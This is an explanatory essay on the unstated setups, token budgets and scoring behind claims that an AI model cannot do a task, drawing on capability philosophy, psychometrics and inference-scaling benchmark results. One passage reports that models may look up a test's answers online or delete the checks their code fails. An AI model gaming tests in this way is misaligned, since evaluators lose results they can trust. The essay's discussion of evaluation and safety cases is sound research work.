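# Unstated resource assumptions in claims that an AI model cannot perform a task

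## What a claim of inability says and what it leaves out

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model, or a class of models, cannot perform a task. Researchers make such claims after a model scores badly on a test, and developers make them when they argue that a model is safe to release. In a typical example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "independently executing multi-day projects" among the tasks that most experts agree the general-purpose AI systems of late 2025 "cannot perform". The entry doesn't specify a number of attempts, a limit on computation or a set of tools.

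Such details matter because nobody can test a model on its own. Every test combines the model with a prompt, a limit on how much text it may produce, surrounding software and a rule for scoring the answer. Changing any of these can change the result.

### How a language model runs

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Each use of the trained model is called inference, and it takes further computation, called inference compute.

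The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 characters of English text for Claude models. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, and the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. The software adds that token to the text, the network computes new scores, and this repeats until the answer ends or the run reaches a limit.

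A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is t, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / t) / Σ_j exp(z_j / t)

A single run shows only one of many outputs that the same model could have produced, and how much those outputs vary depends partly on temperature. If a vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would have a probability of 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. Repeated runs are therefore more alike at low temperatures, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature 0.

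The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that both input and output count toward it. A long job can fill the window, and some software then replaces the earlier parts with a summary so that the work can continue. The window therefore differs from the token budget, which is the most text a model may read and write in a whole run.

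Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often helps on hard problems, but it uses tokens. A model can also use tools by writing a request, for example to run a piece of code, which other software carries out before adding the result to the context. The software that manages this exchange is called the scaffold. It may also keep notes, start new attempts or run several copies of the model together. A model that works toward a goal in a loop of such exchanges is called an agent.

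The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat even the tokenizer and sampling procedure as background conditions. That convention is useful here because it lets "setup" refer to everything else that affects a test result: prompt, sampling, budget, attempts, tools, feedback and scoring. It also separates models from products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other components, so "GPT-5 cannot do this" and "ChatGPT cannot do this" are different claims.

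### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

One verified solution shows that a model can do a task under at least one setup, and no number of later failures changes that. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the task on that attempt, with the prompt, budget and tools it was given.

The essayist Gwern headed one section of *GPT-3*, a page of experiments with the OpenAI model released in 2020, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern argues that the test is whether any prompt works, and that many published "failures" of GPT-3 were failures of the person writing the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same point about safety testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails now may succeed later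 with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of using it.

A right answer needs checking because a model can produce one without doing the task. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. A model can also get a right answer by memorising it or by cheating. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that models may search for a test's answers online or delete the checks that their code fails. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task under some setup. The model may still do it rarely, or only in tidy test conditions.

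A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task under a good setup, and that a model without the ability never passes the test. If the test would reveal an existing ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 41%. In practice, the hard part is knowing how likely the test was to reveal the ability.

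### The full form of an inability claim

An ordinary sentence such as "the model cannot do these tasks" is short for something longer:

Model M succeeds on tasks T at a rate below θ with every setup in a permitted set S that uses at most B in resources.

This is close to the negation of what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis of ability, on which a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. Philosophers dispute that analysis. Denying that such conditions exist means claiming that the model doesn't do the task reliably under any conditions. Each letter in the long version stands for something the short sentence leaves unspecified.

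| Blank | What it fixes | What ordinary wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| M | The model | Which version; whether copies with extra training count as the same model |
| T | The tasks | Whether the claim covers only the test items or a wider class; what counts as solving one |
| S | The permitted setups | Which prompts, tools and scaffolds; how many attempts; what feedback between them |
| B | The most a setup may cost | Tokens, money or hours; per attempt or in total; whether the work of finding a good prompt counts |
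| θ | The success rate that would refute the claim | Whether "cannot" means never, seldom or not reliably |

Whether a claim of inability is true depends heavily on θ. If a model succeeds in four attempts out of ten, the claim that it "cannot do it reliably" is true if reliability means 90%, but the claim that it "cannot do it" is false if that means a success rate below 1%. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present in a model. People use "cannot" both to deny that a capability is robustly present and to assert that it is completely absent, which is a much stronger claim.

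An inability claim based on a success rate over several tasks can also be true when the model can do each of them. Suppose a model always solves the first ten of 20 tasks and none of the others with one prompt, and does the reverse with a second prompt. If S contains only these two setups and θ is 60%, the claim is true of the whole set of tasks, because each setup has a success rate of 50%.

The permitted set S also needs a limit. If it contained every setup, it would include prompts that state the answer and tools that do the whole job, so almost no inability claim could be true. Someone who says "under any setup" must mean any setup that leaves the real work to the model, and has to say which setups qualify. Anyone who offers a counterexample has to do the same.

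### Four claims from one test record

Consider an invented test. An evaluator gives a model 20 tasks, each of which asks it to repair a faulty computer program. The model gets one attempt at each task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, roughly 350,000 characters of English. It cannot execute code, so it never sees whether a repair works. It solves none of the 20. People might draw any of four conclusions from this record, each stronger than the one before:

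1. The model failed here.
2. The model fails under any setup of this kind.
3. The model fails under any setup.
4. Models of this type fail.

"The model failed here" means that the model had no successes in 20 attempts. Supporting that claim takes little more than a sound record of the attempts. The evaluator should read the transcripts to make sure that the scoring program did not reject correct repairs for their format, that the model did not refuse the tasks and that no software fault ended the runs early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists formatting errors and subtle refusals among the problems that summary scores conceal, and adds that the company serving a model may run it in a degraded form. If any of this happened, even this modest conclusion is misleading, because the zero reflects problems with the test rather than the model's ability.

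An evaluator who claims that the model fails under any setup of this kind must first define the kind. A natural choice is one attempt, at most 100,000 tokens and no code execution, with the prompt wording, answer format and temperature free to vary. Because the claim then covers runs that nobody has made, the evaluator needs repeated runs, since each is a random draw and 20 failures are compatible with a success rate above zero. The evaluator also needs more tasks, if T is meant to be program repair in general, and a serious search for a better prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tuning prompts on one part of the test material and reporting results on another, so that the final score does not merely reflect a prompt fitted to the items being scored.

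Extending the claim to "any setup" removes the limits that defined the kind of setup. The evaluator now has to let the model run its code and read the error messages, and has to raise the budget. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists further things to try, including generating several answers and choosing the best, placing the model in an agent scaffold, and having several copies criticise one another's work. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model. If copies with extra training count as the same model, the evaluator must test those as well.

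It is not obvious when to stop such a search. One sign is a plateau, where a larger budget barely improves the score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the test ends as a lower bound on the model's capability. But a plateau under one scaffold is weak evidence of a plateau under another, and Barnett and Thiergart hold that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's best performance. If they are right, test results alone cannot establish that a model is unable to do a task under "any setup". They can support a claim about a large set of setups with stated limits, which is enough for many purposes. A broader claim needs a different kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof, which has its own assumptions.

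"Models of this type fail" also generalises over M. Whoever makes the claim has to define the type, which could be models of this size, language models without tools, or all models built on the same architecture. The evidence must then come from several models of the type that differ in size and training. Each needs its own search for a good setup, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Even many failures are evidence only about existing models. To cover future models, the claim must explain why the failure follows from something that all models of the type share. One checked success by any model of the type refutes the claim.

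That success would not disprove the claim that "the model failed here." A person can therefore defend this weaker claim when challenged and keep using the stronger one, often without noticing the switch.

### Why the gap matters

The difference between what a test showed and what people conclude from it matters most in safety decisions. Developers of advanced models sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these arguments often assume that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. If the tests allowed 100,000 tokens and no code execution, but an attacker will have more tokens and be able to run code, the tests no longer support that assumption. AISI warns that tests run on a tight budget can understate what a model would achieve in realistic use, where people may spend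 more on it.

Some safety arguments state their assumptions. In *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument concludes that AI systems are not capable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic deployment setting", which specifies the conditions covered, though loosely. The argument requires that the systems fail suitable test tasks even after extra training aimed at those tasks, and that the testers be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes making this kind of disclosure a legal requirement. Developers would have to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and regulators would halt development if the justification fell short. The paper acknowledges that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so the rule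 would probably halt much development immediately.

A narrow set of permitted resources is often the right one. A company that wants to know whether a model can answer its customers' questions should test it with the prompt and tools it intends to use, and a failure under those conditions is the result it needs to know about. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse by people, only the capabilities that people can draw out matter. They worry more about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no evaluator found.

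Unstated conditions make disagreements between researchers hard to settle. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* observes that researchers usually resolve conflicting claims about capabilities informally, by showing surprising failures or explaining away apparent successes. Two conflicting results may both be correct if one comes from a single attempt without tools and the other from an agent with a large budget.

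Public debate has the same problem, and readers have less information. One reader of the statement about multi-day projects may picture a chat window and a monthly subscription, while another may picture a team of agents that runs for a week at a company's expense. They can argue at length about whether the statement is true while having different claims in mind.

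## What it means to say that a model can do something

Philosophers and linguists studied the word "can" long before anyone tested language models, mostly as it applies to people. Their work explains how two careful observers can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model can do a task.

### How context changes the meaning of "can"

Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts count. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system allowed it, so in that sense he could speak Finnish. But he had never learned the language, and relative to that further fact he couldn't. Both statements about Lewis are true because they hold different facts fixed. Holding more facts fixed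 can turn a "can" into a "can't", but not the reverse.

Lewis used this to solve a puzzle about a time traveller, Tim, who goes back to 1920 and tries to kill his grandfather the following year. Tim has a good rifle, a clear line of fire and plenty of practice, so by ordinary standards he can do it. Relative to the fact that his grandfather lived until 1957, he can't. Lewis accepted both ways of speaking but not switching between them in mid-argument. Tim will fail, perhaps because a noise distracts him, but Lewis denied that this would show he was unable to kill his grandfather, because "lack of luck is not a temporary lack of ability".

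According to Lewis, fatalists take a fact that people normally ignore when judging what someone can do and disguise it as a relevant one. An evaluator does something similar, usually by accident, when they treat a test's token limit as a fact about the model.

The linguist Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, built a general theory in which "must" means that something follows from a set of background assumptions and "can" means that it is compatible with them. The sentence "this model can't give medical advice" may be true given the company's rules but false given what the model would write if the company allowed it. Speakers rarely say which assumptions they have in mind.

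However, compatibility alone seems too weak to count as ability. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that there is no logical contradiction in someone speaking Finnish without having learned it. Lewis's example therefore needs a stronger kind of compatibility, perhaps compatibility with the laws of nature as well, but Garrett thinks this would make the theory unwieldy.

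Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, give a different counterexample. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Hitting it is compatible with her build and the circumstances, so her sentence is true according to the theory, yet few people would accept it. "I'm able to hit the bullseye" is a stronger claim than "It can happen that I hit the bullseye," which is true. Mandelkern and colleagues do not think "Susie can't hit the bullseye" is clearly true either. On their view, both that sentence and Susie's own may lack a definite truth value.

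### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin apply this work to machine learning using an imaginary vase expert, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Anyone who tests him must choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. His score on vases from the earlier Yuan dynasty is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. The tester must also decide how good the light is, how long Kevin may look and whether he may pick a vase up to feel the glaze. Harding and Sharadin call these the background conditions. For a language model, the background conditions are the setup, and a token budget is much like Kevin's time limit.

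The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention, unlike the boundary between a person and the room they are in. Harding and Sharadin's guiding rule is that whatever stays the same in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary belongs to the background. They accept that a sufficiently complex scaffold may amount to a new model.

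When dim lighting makes an expert do worse at a task, cognitive scientists would say that the expert's performance has suffered but their competence, the ability itself, has not changed. Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluators of AI models often ignore this distinction. They point to experiments in which models scored higher with worked examples in the prompt, a chain of thought, a different sampling procedure or a different way of splitting the input into tokens. In their view, such changes draw out a capability that the model already had.

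### Why "in some conditions" is too generous

On the orthodox analysis of ability, a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers assume this analysis. It implies that failing at a task in poor light does not show that someone lacks the ability, because they might succeed in better light. But it also implies that models have abilities that they plainly lack.

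Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model could give. Requiring a model to succeed reliably excludes UNIFORM if it gets only one attempt. For an arithmetic problem whose answer is one token long, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average. But if the background conditions include a million attempts and a checker that picks out the right answer, UNIFORM succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. This wouldn't show that UNIFORM can do arithmetic, because it is the checker that identifies the right answer.

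A prompt can also contain the answer, as in the earlier example of a model told to reply "57" before being asked for 23 + 34. Requiring reliability does not rule this out, because a prompt could include an answer key for the whole test.

A high score can also come from memorised answers or crude cues. Kevin would get a perfect score if he had already seen every vase and its label, or if the forgeries happened to be the most worn vases and he was sorting by wear. Harding and Sharadin cite real examples of both. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by relying on cues such as how many words the sentences shared. Its performance fell on examples where those cues pointed to the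 wrong answer.

### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin base their remedy on an old idea about human ability, that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. They keep the search over background conditions and add this conditional, so a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do the task.

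Harding and Sharadin put "trying" in quotation marks, and the word doesn't assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add when addition explains its output better than any other activity, such as repeating a number from the prompt. In the test they propose, the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. The table applies this test to a model that answered "57" when asked for 23 + 34.

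| What produced "57" | Replace 23 with 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Is it an attempt to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Output becomes 58 | Output stays 57 | Yes |
| An instruction to reply "57" | Output stays 57 | Output stays 57 | No |
| An instruction to pick a number from 50 to 60 | Output varies at random | Output varies at random | No |
| UNIFORM, by luck | Output varies at random | Output varies at random | No |

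A model can attempt a task and fail. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to an addition problem, 56, however the problem is worded, and answers 57 when a 23 in the problem is changed to 24. That model is attempting to add but getting the sum wrong.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost nothing for the second part to vary. It is also hard to say how much rewording rules out a memorised answer. Because two different processes can produce identical behaviour, researchers may have to look inside the model to learn which one it used.

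### What this implies for negative claims

On this account, an evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do a task should run many test items under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt, and calculate the success rate on the rest. The model lacks the ability only if it does not succeed reliably under any set of conditions.

Discarding non-attempts can reverse a result. Suppose a model receives 100 tasks, refuses or goes off topic in 70, and solves 24 of the other 30. Its success rate is 24% overall but 80% on the tasks it attempts, so the claim that it succeeds less than half the time holds only if non-attempts count as failures. Harding and Sharadin caution that when a model attempts only a narrow range of items, those items are weak evidence about the rest.

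The distinction also separates two ways a change of setup can help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting worked examples in a prompt partly helps by making the model try the right task, whereas a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. Training a model on human ratings so that it refuses harmful requests mostly affects whether it tries. The trained model attempts hate speech far less often, but would write it about as well as before if it tried.

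Training a model not to attempt a task creates a difficulty for the theory that a model can do something if it would succeed when it tried. If the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action. Somebody must also set a threshold for how probable those outputs have to be.

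In practice, the test for trying can also discard the failures that a negative claim depends on. A model that is bad at multiplication may give a different wrong product each time the question is reworded. Its outputs then fail the second part of the test, so the evaluator discards them as non-attempts. Right answers are more likely to stay the same across rewordings, so the remaining outputs make a weak model look like a capable one that seldom tries. Evaluators who use the test should therefore report how many outputs they discarded and read a sample of them.

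### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, approach the question through psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. They argue that a test score is indirect evidence of capability, and that inferring capability from it depends on a theory of what capability is, which evaluators seldom state.

Most AI tests report an average, and so, in Jo and Wilson's analysis, tacitly assume the simplest such theory, classical test theory. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Item response theory instead estimates a hidden ability, θ, from the difficulty of the questions a model gets right:

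P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, and a reflects how strongly the answer depends on ability. (This θ is unrelated to the success rate that would refute an inability claim.) Other theories use a set of skills instead of a single ability and specify which skills each question requires.

All these theories treat errors as random once ability is accounted for. Jo and Wilson think that assumption is tolerable for people but wrong for language models, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. To test the effect of wording, they gave eight tasks to seven small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks included finding a rhyme, judging whether an argument was valid and spotting sarcasm. They asked each question in its original form and in 20 variants.

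Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy on the variants by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model and the task. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average on the variants, while two others scored higher. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on the variants. A brief check of two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, found differences of up to about 8 points on one task and somewhat more on a set of hard science questions.

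The choice of theory affected the conclusions even when the models' answers stayed the same. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower estimated ability on one because that task's questions were easier. In another analysis, the models did badly at recommending films, and a theory with a short list of skills could explain this only as poor social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a theory that also included world knowledge as a skill, weak world knowledge explained much of the poor performance, and the social reasoning scores rose markedly. An evaluator who used only the first theory might have concluded that these models can't reason about people.

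Jo and Wilson do not recommend one theory for every purpose. They ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card that answers four questions:

1. What should a higher score mean?
2. Do the tasks draw on distinct skills, and if so, which?
3. Which sources of variation did the evaluator average over, and which did they hold fixed?
4. Do the conclusions survive under other plausible theories?

On the third question, they averaged over wording but held the sampling settings fixed, and allowed neither extended reasoning nor selection of the best of several answers. Their experiment therefore shows how much wording can matter, but does not test how much a larger budget would.

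Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that benchmarks are rough tools for developers, who need quick and simple numbers. They accept that use, but reply that people also use the same numbers to support broader claims about progress and safety, where the hidden assumptions do harm.

### Which resources belong to the model

The two papers' accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same results. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model succeeds 95% of the time with one and never with the others. For Harding and Sharadin, the model can do the task, provided the good prompt passes the test for trying, because ability depends on the best conditions. If capability means average performance across natural wordings, as it does in the simplest theory that Jo and Wilson test, the model scores just under 5%. The best prompt matters more when assessing the risk from a determined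 attacker, who will search for it, while the average better predicts what ordinary users will experience if they write prompts like those in the test.

Neither paper specifies which tools a model may use or how large its budget may be. A prompt that only gives the answer fails the test for trying, but a prompt that explains long division step by step passes, because the output still depends on the numbers in the right way. Copying out a calculator's result also passes, regardless of whether the model or the calculator deserves the credit. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, however large a budget they require. Jo and Wilson sketch a way to model how much computation a system uses on each question, but they don't test it, and their card lets the evaluator choose the conditions.

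The choice of test conditions is partly a convention, but some conventions suit a given purpose better than others. Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing two models with the same prompt may handicap one of them, and that each should be tested under the conditions in which it does best. Comparisons with people raise the same issue. To predict what a model will do in a particular product, they would vary only what the product's users can change. In a web application, that is usually just the prompt, because the company controls everything else.

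Whether a model succeeds under given conditions is a matter of fact. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it. "It can't produce hate speech" is then true of the company's product, which includes the filter, although the model on its own still can. If the company published the weights, anyone could run the model without the filter, and the same sentence would be false of the downloadable model even though no weight had changed.

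## How a token budget turns into a measured failure

A run ends when it reaches its token budget, even if the model has not finished. There is then usually no answer to score, and the evaluator records a zero, as it would for a wrong answer. The failure count then includes both tasks the model could not do and tasks it was still working on when the run ended. Limits on time, money or the number of turns (exchanges between the model and its tools) have the same effect.

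Suppose a model can solve 10 of 20 tasks if it has enough tokens, but can't solve the other 10 with any budget under this setup. The easiest solvable task takes 50,000 tokens and each of the others takes twice as many as the one before, so the hardest takes 25.6 million.

| Token cap per task | Solved | Cut off too early | Not solvable with this setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10% |
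| 1 million | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 million | 8 | 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 30 million | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |

With a cap of 100,000 tokens, the evaluator records 18 failures, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that the cap caused eight of them.

An agent can quickly use up a token cap in the millions because the model reads the whole context again at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the final text is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million.

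### Why long tasks fail first

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve them. The data covered 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Token use rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because the pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI thinks the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens and wasteful agents are only part of the explanation. Individual tasks varied widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

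If this relationship holds, a fixed cap stops models from completing the longest tasks without affecting short ones. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail.

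Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons the cost of running models is rising. Models are completing larger tasks, and they may also be using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Larger tasks alone can make an old token budget too small.

Long tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to a token cap. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family of models on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Output length grew as a power of problem size, while the probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially. A small, constant risk of error at each step would produce such a decline. With a 1% risk per step, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 200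 steps 13% of the time. More tokens would help only if the model used them to find and correct its errors.

### Capability curves

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, observed that a single score is not objective if the compute can vary, because the score depends on how much compute the tester allowed. Brown likewise argued for plotting performance against compute, which gives a capability curve, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference.

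An evaluator can draw the whole curve from runs at one large budget by noting when each run succeeded. Let s_i be the final score of run i, usually 1 or 0, and let κ_i be the number of tokens that the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's contribution at budget t is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the capability curve S(t) is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. The method assumes that a model with a small budget would have worked in the same way up to the cap. A model that knew about the cap might have answered sooner.

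In the invented example, each doubling of the budget adds one solved task, or 5 percentage points, until the curve plateaus at 50%. The rising part looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread charts of this type. The steady rise makes it easy to miss that each further 5 points requires twice the budget.

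### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured capability curves on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested six models on five of these benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. For the other two benchmarks, they reused AISI's data from five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and from ten models on 71 shorter cyber exercises, with up to 50 million.

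The setup let models work for a long time. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier turns, a technique called context compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each model ran five times on every task in each condition. To stop unproductive loops, the software ended a run when a separate language model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent.

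The table shows the average gain between the typical budget in published tests and the much larger budget in the experiment. Where typical budgets cover a range, the starting point is the top of that range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
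| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a command-line terminal) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

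TerminalBench's gain was small, but its token budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its score was rising almost as fast as FrontierMath's, though such a small range of budgets gives only a rough estimate. HealthBench scores barely improved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains differed widely between models.

AISI reported a much larger effect for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, though AISI did not specify whether this meant percentage points. The two results are compatible because they cover mostly different token ranges. McFadyen and colleagues started counting at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench, which is past most of AISI's range, and at 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, which is past all of it.

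The choice of starting point matters because budgets described as "typical" vary widely. TerminalBench's public rules set a time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. The 7.3 million token figure corresponds to the maximum. For SWE-Bench Pro, published limits of 50 to 250 turns correspond to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. AISI's figure is the relevant one for judging whether a failure at 1 million tokens means much, while the smaller gains are relevant to tests that already had generous budgets.

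### What counted as a success

McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone who uses a model without an answer key has to pick one answer. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer kept it.

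Feedback also contributed to the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. Models typically made many short attempts at these questions and needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the improvement from resubmitting. Part of the gain therefore came from the checker, as with the random program UNIFORM, although the researchers removed multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. They consider such feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, such as when a programmer can run the code.

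The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 public problems, some of which may have appeared in the newer models' training data. The main experiment used one simple scaffold for all five benchmarks, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound. They also found that splitting the same budget across separate runs helped on some benchmarks, so a claim that a model cannot perform a task may also depend on how many attempts it was allowed.

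Newer models gained more from large budgets on several benchmarks, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A fixed cap can therefore constrain newer models less on familiar tasks while still hiding their ability to do harder ones.

### Time horizons in cybersecurity

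According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, earlier models often plateaued quickly even with larger budgets, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

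Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. At the 50-million-token cap, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But a serious test needs many tasks and several runs of each, so the total cost can still be high. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

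The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI uses an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The claim that no model can reliably complete eight-hour cyber tasks would therefore hold only at the smaller budget.

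The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every five months at the smaller budget, they would seem to double about every three months at the larger one. These figures come from one organisation's cyber tasks, and other fields may have different trends.

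### When a plateau is informative

METR (2026) considers it typical of most current tasks that agents' performance flattens sooner than people's as spending rises. To identify a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope of each curve over the last doubling of the budget:

g_cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

With S in percentage points, this is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They called a curve flat if the slope was below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens.

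This standard is strict for small samples, and the label "still rising" may depend on one or two runs. On FrontierMath, a model had 60 runs in each feedback condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of about 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks scored right or wrong, two late successes in 500 runs pass the threshold.

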